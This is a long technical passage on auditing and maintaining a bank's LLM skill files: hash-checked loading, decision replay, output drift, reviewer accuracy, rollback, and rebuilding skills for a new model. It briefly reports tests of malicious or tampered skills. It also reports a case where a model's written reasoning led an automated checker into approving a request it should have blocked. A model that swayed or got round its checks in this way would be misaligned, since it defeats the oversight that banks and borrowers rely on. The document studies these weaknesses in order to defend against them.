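The harness may load a different file from the approved one, even when the signed release is intact. An engineer might fix a problem directly on one server, another server might keep an old copy in its cache, or an attacker might replace the file after the review.

Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, address this with a system called SIGIL, which they published in May 2026. It shares only its name with the SIGIL that translates skill files into programs. It works in three stages:

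1. The developer submits a skill with a list of the tools and data it needs. SIGIL computes the skill's identifier as *H*(content ‖ developer ‖ previous version ‖ time), where *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins the items together. Any edit gives a new identifier, and each version points to the one before.
2. Reviewers vote on the skill. If they approve it, SIGIL stores it in a tamper-evident registry with their report.
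3. When a model requests a skill, a program called the loader compares the file with the registry and checks its permissions. Only then does the text enter the model's context. The model has no other way to load a skill.

SIGIL can also store only a file's hash and leave the file on its owner's machine, which would suit a document such as a bank's credit policy. Public reviewers deposit tokens and lose some for bad votes, but a bank could use its own staff's signatures instead.

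Shen and colleagues tested the system on 1,079 public skills, of which they labelled 779 malicious.

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions in a new skill | 93 malicious skills | 97.6% accuracy |
| Approved file altered on the user's machine | 250 altered files | The loader blocked all of them |
| Altered files submitted as new versions | The same 250 files | Reviewers rejected 95.1% |
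| Attacks that combine several skills | 33 malicious skills | 90.2% mitigated, by limiting permissions |
| Review of the whole collection | 1,079 skills | Missed 1.5% of malicious skills and rejected 4.5% of harmless ones |

The second result is the most useful to a bank because it follows from comparing hashes and does not depend on anyone's judgement. It holds as long as nobody replaces the loader.

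The review results are less certain. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they used scanning software to help choose and label the skills, and some of the review methods they tested are also scanners. Their reviewers were a fixed panel of six automatic methods with equal votes. The mix of skills was also unusual. If 0.4% of outside skills are malicious, as the survey of public registries found, 1,000 skills would contain four malicious ones, and the panel would also reject about 45 harmless ones.

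Loading a skill took an average of 51.7 milliseconds with the fastest of four registries and 157.6 milliseconds with the slowest. Fetching the record took almost all of that time, and the loader's own checks took less than half a millisecond. The delay hardly matters for a credit assessment that takes the model several seconds to draft.

The loader would also accept a mistake that had been approved. If the credit officer had signed the draft pattern with the old minimum of 2.5, the pattern's hash would match every time.

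### Reconstructing a decision and running it again

The auditor can reconstruct the October decision without the model by reading the stored record and following the figures from the accounts to the refusal. Replaying the decision means giving the same model the same prompt to see whether it produces the same draft, which is impossible once the vendor has withdrawn the model.

The bank can also rerun its own software on stored model responses. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores each response under a hash of the entire request, including the instructions, the model's identifier and the tool definitions. When the harness builds the same request again, it receives the stored response. The auditor could use this to check that the output check treats October's draft as the record states, but not to find out how the model would respond to a new call. The replay also needs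 the stored tool results. NovaFabric replayed stored model responses without calling a live model, but only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to completion, because it did not supply the stored tool results.

Some of the auditor's questions, such as whether the model would have reported 2.25 without the pattern, can be answered only by running the model again. The bank has to make those runs while it still has the model and keep the results. For every refusal and every borrower near a threshold, it could generate the draft five times on the day of the decision and store all five versions. Before a planned replacement of the base model, it should repeat the validation tests and archive every answer. If the bank needs to rerun cases years later, it has to use a model whose weights it holds, and keep the software and settings that run it.

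### How far repeated runs differ

A rerun can give a different answer even while the model is still available. In *LLM Output Drift*, Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) ran each of several financial tasks 16 times at temperature zero, which should remove chance from the choice of tokens. Two small models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, produced identical text every time, but GPT-OSS-120B, with 120 billion, did so in only 12.5% of runs. One known cause is that servers process requests from several users in batches, and the batch size slightly changes the arithmetic. Khatchadourian and Franco cite a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 identical requests to a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different answers.

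The conclusion that models of the largest size are unsuitable for regulated work goes too far. It rests on tests of only one model of that size, in which any difference in wording counted as a failure. A credit officer needs two drafts to support the same decision, but they don't have to match word for word. The OCC's framework treats variation as a reason to adapt controls.

When a model repeats a case, its decision varies less than the steps it takes to get there. Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases in July 2026. On average, 94% to 95% of the runs for a case gave its most common decision, but only 45% to 52% followed its most common sequence of tool calls, inputs and results. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 reached the same decision in all three runs, although its searches for earlier repairs gave different results. The first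 run used a slightly different search term and found nothing, while the other two found a record of 50 similar cases.

Harder judgements vary more between runs. In November 2026 Liu reported that two runs on the same return data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with Claude Opus 5.5, 15% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% with GPT-6.1 Terra. The data contained no signal or a very weak one, so the rates for a coverage ratio should be much lower. Average scores hide this variation because they can stay the same while individual borrowers' results change. In *QuantEval* (2026), models' average scores on finance questions varied by less than one percentage point between runs.

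A model can give the same answer on every run and still be wrong. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, a model returned "investigate" in all three runs for a discrepancy of 2,000 cents, although the rule required it to escalate discrepancies of 1,000 cents or more. In another test, one automated checker repeated its verdicts more consistently than a second (98.7% against 93.1%) but matched the written rules far less often (54.5% against 82.6%).

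Measured consistency also depends on the number of runs. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that *k* runs all agree is 0.9*ᵏ* + 0.1*ᵏ*. That is 73% for three runs and 43% for eight. To compare this year's consistency with last year's, the bank has to use the same number of runs.

### The model's stated reasons

The October draft may contain the sentence "Coverage is 2.25 because clause 4.2 requires EBIT." Even if that is correct about the policy, it may not describe how the model arrived at 2.25. The tool log is better evidence of the calculation because it shows that coverage.py received 9.0m and 4.0m. The record should keep the model's explanation but label it as the model's output.

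A persuasive explanation can also mislead whoever checks it. In a banking test, Khatchadourian had two automated checkers decide whether a model could grant a customer a referral offer that had already expired. One checker approved 18 of 20 requests when it could see the model's written reasoning, but only 1 of 20 when it could not. The other blocked every request either way. This was a single task that he selected, and removing the reasoning also shortened the input. The result is still a good reason to keep the model's reasoning out of what an automated checker sees.

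Stated confidence is no more reliable. In Liu's main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 gave the forecasts it endorsed an average probability of 59%, but 41% of them beat the historical average. The stated probability added almost no information beyond the model's yes or no answer.

### How well people catch errors in drafts

The bank may be counting on the analyst who reads every draft to catch what the other controls miss. Studies that plant errors in AI output suggest that reviewers miss many of them. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors checked AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught between a quarter and a third of the errors, and were about as likely to miss an omission as a false statement. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected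 to 10% of correct ratings.

Warnings don't solve the problem. The marketing and sales staff in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) knew that the AI often made mistakes in analysing data, and the researchers asked them to look for errors. They still frequently missed serious flaws, many of which could be spotted without technical knowledge.

None of these studies involved credit officers, who may do better on a ratio they calculate every day. But if the bank drafts 5,000 assessments a year and 5% contain an error, reviewers as accurate as the *EduPanel* experts would catch 110 of the 250 errors and query 475 correct drafts.

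Reviewers' attention may fall further as the drafts improve. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker in *Another potential AI problem* that if you come to work every day and find nothing wrong, "your brain will tune out". The bank can counter this by slipping drafts with known errors into the queue and counting how many the analysts catch, provided that software removes those drafts before they reach a real decision.

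Requiring specific checks also helps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on financial drafts with planted errors. The reviewer caught 32% of the faulty drafts with one lookup in the company's accounts, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The test involved no people, but people also find a wrong figure mainly by comparing it with the source. The bank's review screen could therefore show the page of the accounts that contains EBIT and make the analyst enter the figure before showing the draft's verdict. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit assessment, likewise gives the reviewer the prediction, the policy evidence and the explanation as separate items. The effect of that separation on reviewers' accuracy has not yet been tested.

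### Signals, thresholds and owners

Monitoring should alert the bank to problems before an auditor does. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework suggests that a bank may set thresholds based on the consequences of a use, how much its results normally vary and how fast it changes. The figures below are invented for a bank that drafts about 400 assessments a month.

| Signal | Threshold | Owner | First response |
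|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrule the draft's verdict | 30 or more a month, or fewer than 8 | Credit officer who owns the patterns | Read the overruled drafts, or test whether reviewers are still checking |
| A file never loads | No use in three months | Owner of the file | Look for requests that needed it; then correct the index or retire the file |
| Regressions on a fixed weekly test | Any new wrong pass, or a fall beyond normal variation | Independent validator | Repeat the test and compare it with the previous release |
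| Selector errors | More than 2 in 100 sampled requests, or any policy test without the coverage pattern | Engineer | Correct the index and recheck the affected drafts |
| Hash mismatch at loading | One | Engineer | Block the draft and find out who changed the file |
| Planted errors that reviewers miss | More than 2 in 10 | Head of credit operations | Change the review screen or the workload |

The upper limit for overrides is based on staff normally overruling 5% of drafts, or 20 a month. At that rate, chance alone would produce 30 or more overrides in about 2% of months. At a limit of 25, false alarms would be common enough that people would start to ignore them. The lower limit exists because a sudden drop in overrides may mean that analysts have stopped reading the drafts.

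The count of overrides is useful only if analysts give a reason for each one. An analyst who writes "The draft used last year's accounts" is reporting an error in the system. If the reason is "I know this borrower's management", the analyst is recording a difference of judgement, and the pattern may not need to change.

It is harder to tell why a file never loads. A pattern for government-guaranteed loans could go unused all year because no borrower had a guarantee, or because the selector missed the guarantee when there was one. The owner can search the requests for the word "guarantee" to find out which.

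Before setting the threshold for the weekly paired test, the validator should run it several times in an ordinary week to learn how much the results vary when nothing has changed.

### Emergency edits and rollback

Suppose that in March 2027 the bank releases a reworded coverage pattern. The new wording leads the model to take "adjusted EBIT", which leaves out one-off costs, and coverage.py then divides the wrong figure correctly. A week later an analyst notices a borrower that should have failed. The bank's response could run as follows:

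1. The engineer suspends automatic drafting of the coverage section, and analysts calculate the ratio by hand.
2. The engineer restores the last good release as a whole, because patterns, index and scripts depend on each other.
3. The validator runs a short test against the current policy before drafting resumes.
4. The engineer searches the decision records for the hash of the faulty file and finds 63 assessments that loaded it.
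5. Credit officers recalculate all 63 and correct any decision that was wrong.

The fourth step is quick only because every record contains the hashes of the files it used. Without those hashes, the bank would have to recheck every assessment from that week.

An old release can contain outdated policy. If the engineer restored one from August 2026, the model would again apply the minimum of 2.5. The engineer should restore the most recent release that passes today's tests.

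Sometimes no earlier release is good enough, and the bank has to edit a file at once. The credit officer and an engineer could then both sign the edit after the short test and set it to expire in five working days. If the full review has not approved the edit by then, the harness stops loading it. SIGIL keeps the previous version available while a new one awaits review, which suits ordinary updates, but in an emergency the bank also needs a way to block the old version immediately.

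Rolling back a skill library restores its text but not the model that uses it. If the vendor has changed the model, the October files will now run with different weights or server software, and the answers may still be wrong. Such changes can be accidental. Khatchadourian and Franco recall that in September 2025 Anthropic traced odd output from Claude to a fault in the software that picks tokens, which appeared only when the servers grouped certain numbers of requests. Some vendors also offer a model only under an undated name, so they can replace the model without changing the name. Liu had this problem with two OpenAI models and reran the original test alongside the new one, so that a change in the model would not be mistaken for an effect of the new instructions.

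The bank can find the cause of a drop in performance by running the current and previous releases of the library on the same cases on the same day. If only the current release does worse than before, its text is probably the cause. If both do worse, the likely cause is the model, the harness or the data. The bank can then move to a dated earlier version of the model if the vendor still offers one. Otherwise it has to go back to doing that task manually, which it should have practised beforehand.

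### Libraries that update themselves from feedback

Analysts' corrections show where the library fails, and software can turn them into edits automatically. In September 2026 Meta described a system of this kind for an internal compliance team. Its library holds more than 200 files, divided between "knowledge" files that state the company's positions and "recipes" that set out how to analyse a question. Each correction from an expert goes through four stages:

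1. **Diagnosis.** A model checks whether the files already contained the right answer. If they did, it blames the recipe. If they did not, it records a gap in the knowledge. If experts disagree among themselves, the question goes back to them.
2. **Editing.** Other models draft the smallest change that should fix the problem. A separate model looks for faults in the change without knowing the reason for it, and ordinary code checks for broken references.
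3. **Testing.** The system reruns the original case, and a judge that doesn't know what changed compares the result with the expert's correction. It then runs a set of regression tests. If either test fails, it drafts a new edit.
4. **Approval.** A human expert reviews the edit with its full history. Once the expert approves it, the case joins the regression tests.

Meta reports that there were no regressions in six weeks of development and that experts found the output useful "almost all the time". It does not report the number of edits or test cases. The system redrafts any edit that fails the tests, which partly explains the absence of regressions. An edit that passes on a later attempt may fit only those tests, as with the repeated drafts in ASDA.

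The diagnosis has the same gap as ASDA's. When the files contained the right answer, the system always attributes the error to the recipe, even though the model may have ignored a correct recipe.

Meta says an expert can review an edit "in 30 seconds". That is long enough to read a changed line, but not to open the policy clause it depends on or check other files for conflicts. Given how many errors reviewers miss, the bank should give them as much time to review an edit as any other pattern.

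Systems that skip the testing stage can make a model less accurate. In *SkillCommit*, He and Yang (2026) compared several methods that learn from experience, including ACE, which builds a playbook of short entries. ACE lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from an unaided 72% to 51% on a set of airline rules and from 28.9% to 6.7% on a set of basketball rules, although it helped on two legal tasks. Their own method scored 96% and 71.1% on the same two sets of rules. It merges lessons into a broader skill only if the model still solves every case the lessons came from, and it keeps the old versions. He and Yang ran the rival methods themselves, so their set-up may explain part of the gap, but ACE's falls below the unaided scores are still a clear warning against skipping tests.

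At the bank, an analyst's correction is evidence of a problem, but it does not set policy. An analyst who wants a client's loan approved could "correct" the draft to use EBITDA, and after three such corrections an automatic system might add that change to the pattern. The bank can let software draft any edit, but it should decide in advance who must approve the edit before it reaches a live prompt.

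| Proposed edit | Approval before use |
|---|---|
| Threshold, definition, exception or prohibition | Credit officer, and the compliance officer if it could turn a fail into a pass |
| Description in the index | Credit officer and engineer, after the selector tests |
| Script, permission or output check | An engineer who did not write it, with expected results from the credit officer |
| New test case or approved answer | Credit officer, because a wrong answer would make the tests enforce the mistake |
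| Order of headings or layout of the draft | None if the automatic tests pass; the owner reads it within a week |

Many small edits can add up to a large change even if each one passes its own check. The validator should therefore compare the current library with the last fully validated release every quarter, using cases never given to the updating system.

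## Regenerating the library when the base model changes

In February 2027 the vendor tells the invented bank that it will withdraw the bank's base model at the end of May. The bank can copy every skill file to the successor model in an afternoon. But it built the library from the old model's errors and tested it only on that model, so it does not know whether the same text will help the new one.

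### Retirement, silent updates and upgrades

A bank faces a fixed deadline when a vendor retires its base model. Anthropic had already withdrawn Haiku 3.5 from its own interface when Yim and colleagues tested ASDA on it, so they used OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many vendors' models. A bank could rarely do this at short notice, because the reseller would be a new supplier handling its borrowers' data.

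The bank should compare the time it needs to change models with the notice it gets under the vendor's published policy and its own contract. Suppose it needs a week to try the new model, a week to build new files, two weeks to read them, two weeks for the full tests and four weeks to run both systems side by side. That makes ten weeks, with no allowance for a failed test. If the contract guarantees only eight weeks' notice, the bank has to start testing each successor when the vendor releases it, before any notice arrives.

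When a provider silently updates the model behind an undated name, the bank learns of it from its weekly test, if at all. By then the bank can no longer run the old model, so it can compare the new answers only with the old model's answers that it stored.

The bank chooses the date of a voluntary upgrade, and the new model may bring a larger gain than the library did. In Yim and colleagues' arithmetic tests, Haiku 4.5 with no skills beat Haiku 3.5 with its best library by about six points.

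### Four options for the old library

| Option | What the bank does | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Loads the old library unchanged | It clearly improves on the new model alone, and a rebuilt library does no better |
| Repair | Narrows or deletes the patterns that break correct answers | A few patterns cause most of the damage |
| Regenerate | Builds new patterns from the new model's errors | The new model makes different mistakes |
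| Retire | Runs the new model without a pattern, or without any | The pattern makes no difference, and no policy rule depends on it |

The bank can choose a different option for each pattern. *SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes the last option, running the model with no skill. The software does this when the cases a new skill fixes don't outnumber the cases it breaks by a large enough margin, and it discards that skill.

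### A net loss of seven questions

Yim and colleagues tested the first option by moving a library to the next model in the same family. With skills built from Haiku 3.5's errors, Haiku 4.5 scored 62.33% on the 300 arithmetic test questions, 2.33 points below its score without skills. Skills built from its own errors raised its score by 5.00 points. They conclude that reusing skills across model generations is unlikely to help and can harm the stronger model.

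The fall amounts to a net loss of seven questions. The paper does not report how many individual answers changed, but its results by question type show that at least 13 did. The multiple-choice score rose by 2.16 points, which fits three more correct answers out of 139, and the open-ended score fell by 6.21 points, which fits ten fewer out of 161. If exactly 13 answers changed, an exact paired test gives a two-sided probability of about 0.09 that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. More changes with the same net loss would weaken the evidence further. With 30 answers gained and 37 lost, for example, the probability would be about 0.46. The overall fall therefore does not show, at the usual 5% significance level, that the old skills did harm.

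The decline on open-ended questions is a stronger signal. The net loss of ten correct answers across 161 questions is statistically significant at the 5% level if no more than five answers changed from wrong to right. This result is also more relevant to credit work, but it deserves somewhat less weight because it is the worse of two subgroup results.

The experiment gives stronger evidence that new skills beat old ones than that old ones do damage. Haiku 4.5 got 209 of the 300 questions right with its own skills and 187 with the borrowed ones. That difference of 22 would be statistically significant at the 5% level unless more than about 114 questions were answered correctly with one library but not the other, which seems unlikely.

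### Evidence that skills can carry over

Other studies are more encouraging about reuse. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gave six other models the skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had developed for itself, and the share of tasks those models completed rose by 35 to 44 percentage points. These skills had an unusual advantage because the system wrote them task by task, with up to five rounds in which the benchmark's own test showed whether each attempt had passed, and the other models then faced the same tasks. A bank's pattern has to work for borrowers that played no part in building it.

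Results on fresh cases are more mixed. Ma and colleagues tried 120 combinations of source model, receiving model and benchmark. The receiving model did at least as well with the borrowed skill as without skills in 70% of them, and it gained more than five points in 42%. In the other 30%, the borrowed skill lowered the score. The 70% includes some combinations where the change was zero by construction, because a skill that had failed the check on its source model counted as no skill. Each benchmark had only 100 cases, so many of the small changes in either direction could be chance.

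Skills built for a larger model also tend to help smaller models in the same family. In *SKILLOPT*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) moved spreadsheet and mathematics skills from GPT-5.4 to two smaller versions, which gained 3.0 to 9.4 points. In three of the four cases, skills built for the smaller model helped it more.

The way a method writes a skill also matters. *SKILLADAM* (2026) tests GPT-5.4-mini with skills that two methods built using GPT-5.5 for a household game. One skill lowered the smaller model's score from 73.1% to 66.4%, while the other raised it to 82.8%. The models and the game were the same, so the difference in scores comes mainly from the text of the skills.

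In *SkillSmith*, Jiang, Xie and Tang (2026) used Qwen3.6-27B to build skills for operating phone apps and office software. The same skills, unchanged, raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 17.9% to 66.1% on the phone tasks and from 73.9% to 81.7% on the office tasks.

Skills developed with one model can sharply raise or lower another model's scores. In *WikiSkill*, Tang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2026) gave skills developed with Qwen-3.5-4B, a small model, to four stronger models. The mathematics skills raised Gemini-3.5-Flash's mathematics score from 33.0% to 67.5%, but the spreadsheet skills cut its spreadsheet score from 50.5% to 18.1%. Across the 20 combinations of stronger model and benchmark, scores rose in 15 and fell in five. Only two fell by more than 1.2 points, both on spreadsheets.

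| Skills moved from → to | Task | No skills | Borrowed skills | Own skills | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 3.5 → Haiku 4.5 | Financial arithmetic | 64.7% | 62.3% | 69.7% | Yim and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-4B → Gemini-3.5-Flash | Spreadsheets | 50.5% | 18.1% | 76.6% | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-4B → Gemini-3.5-Flash | Mathematics | 33.0% | 67.5% | 72.6% | Tang and colleagues |
| Qwen-3.5-4B → Gemma-4-31B | Mathematics | 33.9% | 73.1% | 56.7% | Tang and colleagues |
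| Claude Opus 4.6 → GPT-5.2 | Professional tasks | 29.6% | 65.0% | 69.8% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 36.1% | 45.5% | 47.5% | Yang and colleagues |

A model usually performs better with skills borrowed from another model than with none, and better still with its own. The table shows exceptions to both patterns, so neither can replace a test on the bank's own cases.

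### Why the results differ

Tang and colleagues traced the damage on spreadsheets to workarounds in the small model's skills. These skills prescribed single-line Python commands and rules for converting text, which kept the small model from making errors when it ran code. Gemini could have written one complete script, but the skills made it follow the same piecemeal method. They also prescribed extra diagnostic steps, which could make Gemini reach its action limit before it finished.

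The skills Jiang and colleagues built are mostly facts about the software. In one typical failure, the model printed a stored password, got only asterisks and searched for the password elsewhere, even though the program still held the real one and could pass it to the login function. A fact like this is equally useful to any model that lacks it.

Their results also indicate how much of a skill's benefit depends on the particular model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the first version from its own attempts at the tasks, and that version raised Qwen's scores by 30.0 to 43.5 points. Revisions based on Qwen's failures added only 1.2 to 12.3 points. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the revisions, because they came second, when fewer errors were left to fix.

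A skill's effect also depends on the receiving model's starting score. Mistral Large 3, one of the six models that Zhang and colleagues tested, completed 4.9% of the tasks without skills, so a bad skill could lower its score by at most 4.9 percentage points. Haiku 4.5 had 194 correct answers that a bad instruction could break. A model with a high starting score can still improve, as Gemma's result on the office tasks shows, but only if the skill supplies something the model lacks.

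Many of the encouraging results also come from moving skills to a weaker model. A bank that replaces its model usually moves to a stronger one, and its library may contain workarounds that the new model does not need. Suppose the old model often miscopied long figures, so the library includes an instruction to round each figure to one decimal place before dividing. A borrower has EBIT of 9.94m and interest expense of 3.64m. Coverage is 2.73, which fails the minimum of 2.75. Rounding first gives 9.9 / 3.6 = 2.75, which passes. This occasional error may have been acceptable with the old model because rounding reduced copying mistakes, but a new model that copies figures correctly would make the same error with no benefit from rounding.

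### Separating policy rules from corrections

The bank can limit this problem by keeping policy rules separate from corrections for a particular model's tendencies. Policy rules state what the bank requires and remain valid whichever model it runs. The bank should rebuild the corrections when it replaces the model they were written for.

```
credit-assessment/
├── SKILL.md                    index, retested for each model
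├── policy/
│   ├── coverage.md             clause 4.2: EBIT, minimum 2.75
│   └── covenants.md            which definition applies
├── corrections/
│   └── model-2027/
│       └── wrong-period.md     figures from the wrong year
└── scripts/
    └── coverage.py             calculates the policy ratio
```

A credit officer can sort most sentences by asking whether a newly hired analyst would need them. The analyst would need to know that the policy test uses EBIT, but would not need the instruction to round every figure before dividing. A correction may refer to a policy file but should never repeat its figures, so that the engineer has fewer copies to find when the credit committee next changes the minimum.

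Existing skill files rarely make such distinctions. *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 widely used skill packages and found that 96.8% contained at least two of four kinds of content: overall planning and checking, advice for particular situations, instructions for tools, and scripts. Its method, which updates and checks each kind separately, outscored three rival methods in all 36 settings tested. However, the paper divides the content differently from the proposal here, and its scores do not isolate the effect of the division when the model changes. Separating policy from corrections is therefore a reasonable inference from the transfer results, but the bank would have to test it.

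The bank can also make its corrections less dependent on one model by building them from several models' errors. Belikova, Parchiev and colleagues (2026) found in *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* that skills built from several models' recorded attempts reached 73.1% accuracy across models, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% for skills built from a single model's. The bank could run its build cases on the new model and on a fallback model from a second vendor. If both models make the same mistake, the policy text may be missing a rule.

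Their results are also a reason not to lend a skill to another department. A skill for PDF files raised scores in the job role it came from, but lowered them by 4.8 to 7.5 points when they moved it between project managers' and data scientists' tasks.

### The replacement step by step

1. **Freeze a test set.** The bank sets aside 400 recent borrowers that nobody has used to build or repair either library.
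2. **Run the existing system.** The old model answers the test cases with the old library while the vendor still offers it.
3. **Run the new model without skills, then with the old library.** These runs reveal what the new model can already do and what the old text adds.
4. **Build new corrections.** The bank applies ASDA or a similar method to the new model's errors on a separate set of cases, and leaves the policy files unchanged.
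5. **Run the new model with the new library.** The validator compares all the results by paired test and reads every wrong pass.
6. **Account for every old rule.** The credit officer records where each pattern went and why.
7. **Review the new text.** The same people sign it as for a first library.
8. **Run both systems in parallel, then switch.** The old system stays in charge until the bank has explained their disagreements.
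9. **Archive the old system.** The bank keeps its files, settings and answers with the test results and the record of where each rule went.

In an invented example, the test gives these results. The last two columns compare each library with the new model alone.

| System | Right out of 400 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old library | 340 | | |
| New model, no skills | 348 | | |
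| New model, old library | 344 | 18 | 22 |
| New model, new library | 366 | 27 | 9 |

The new model did slightly better without skills than with the old library. The difference of 18 against 22 could easily be chance, so the test shows neither benefit nor harm from the old library. Without this comparison, the bank would have seen only that the score rose from 340 to 344 after it copied the files across, and might have concluded that the old library still worked. The new library's lead of 27 to 9 would arise by chance in about 0.4% of tests if there were no real difference.

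The bank should also compare the two libraries case by case. Suppose the new one gets 31 cases right that the old one gets wrong, and the reverse is true for nine. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tests, which is good evidence for regenerating. If the gap were 12 to 10, the bank could reasonably keep or repair the old library, since its patterns are already approved.

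### Rules that disappear in a rebuild

A library built only from errors has rules only for mistakes the model made. If the new model happens to use the right covenant definition in every build case, ASDA won't write a covenant pattern. The test score may not drop, but the bank loses a written rule that its officers approved, and the model may need that rule for an unusual loan agreement that wasn't in the build or test cases.

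The separate policy folder protects most of these rules. The first time the bank divides its library, though, it has to go through the old patterns one by one. Part of that record could look like this:

| Old text | Kind | Decision | Cases that check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy coverage uses EBIT, with a minimum of 2.75 | Policy | Keep unchanged | Borrowers just above and below 2.75 |
| A covenant test uses the loan agreement's definition | Policy | Keep unchanged | Requests that need both tests |
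| If the accounts do not state EBIT, add interest expense back to profit before tax | Policy, although the teacher model wrote it as a correction | Keep after the credit officer confirms it | Accounts with no EBIT line |
| Do not substitute EBITDA | Correction | Drop if the new model respects the definition without it | Accounts that give EBITDA prominence |
| Round each figure before dividing | Correction | Drop | Long figures near the threshold |

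The third row is the kind of entry most easily lost. It was added to the library to fix one model's mistake, but it defines how the bank measures earnings, and a human analyst would need it too.

### Running both systems in parallel

During the parallel run, both systems draft every new assessment, and the analyst sees only the old system's draft. Software compares the two verdicts and sends the disagreements to a credit officer. If there are 400 assessments a month and the systems disagree on 5% of them, the officer reads 20 cases a month. A fault that affects one borrower in 200 has about an 87% chance of occurring at least once in those 400 assessments.

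The comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make, so the officer should also read a random sample of the cases where the two agree. After a silent update or abrupt retirement of the base model, the bank can no longer run the old system. It can instead compare the new drafts with analysts' own calculations, but this takes longer, so it should begin with a small share of the assessments.

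The bank should switch one use at a time and keep the old system ready until the vendor withdraws the model.

### How much the bank has to revalidate

As Yim and colleagues say, a bank that regenerates its library has no fine-tuned weights to revalidate. However, none of its old test results apply to the new base model. In their transfer experiment, skills that clearly helped Haiku 3.5 gave Haiku 4.5 no overall benefit. A credit officer who had read and approved the files could not have predicted this difference from the text.

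Regeneration avoids retraining an adapter, but retraining is usually a small part of the work. The new system needs the same behavioural tests whether the adapter is regenerated or retrained.

| Change | What carries over | What the bank must repeat |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor alters the model behind an undated name | Approval of the text; review of the scripts' code | All tests of behaviour, compared with stored answers |
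| New base model with the old library | Approval of the text; review of the scripts' code | All tests of behaviour, including a run without skills |
| New base model with new corrections | Approval of unchanged policy rules; review of the scripts' code | All tests of behaviour; reading of the new corrections and index, and a search for conflicts with the policy files |
| New harness with the same model and library | Approval of the text | Selector and tool checks, then the main paired test |

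The change in the last row is easy to overlook because the model and the files stay the same. Yang and colleagues developed a mathematics skill for GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and then used it in Claude Code, where it added only 1.6 points, compared with 15.7 for a skill developed in Claude Code. But a spreadsheet skill moved the same way worked about as well as one developed in Claude Code.

If the bank also replaces the language model that judges written explanations, the old and new scores are no longer comparable, so the new judge should also score the old system's stored answers.

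### Fees and working hours

Building and refining a library with ASDA costs $97 to $146 in model fees, and Yim and colleagues therefore describe regenerating it for each new model as feasible. Jiang and colleagues spent $77 to $88 on each of their skills. Neither range includes the cost of having people check the result. At a hypothetical rate of $80 an hour, the 45 hours needed to read a library of 120 patterns would cost $3,600, about 25 times the model fees for the more expensive ASDA library.

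Separating the policy rules reduces how much reviewers have to read. Suppose 50 of the 120 patterns are policy rules that stay the same, and the new model needs 40 corrections. At ten minutes per correction, the credit officer and the compliance officer would each spend just under seven hours, and the validator, who samples a quarter of the corrections, would spend less than two. Total review time would fall from 45 hours to 15. The number of pairs to check for conflicts would also fall, from 7,140 to 2,780, because the bank has already compared the policy rules with one another.

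Rewriting fewer patterns does not reduce the testing, because the work depends on the number of borrowers in the test. Putting 400 borrowers through the new model in three versions, three times each, takes 3,600 runs, and the officers still have to mark the explanations.
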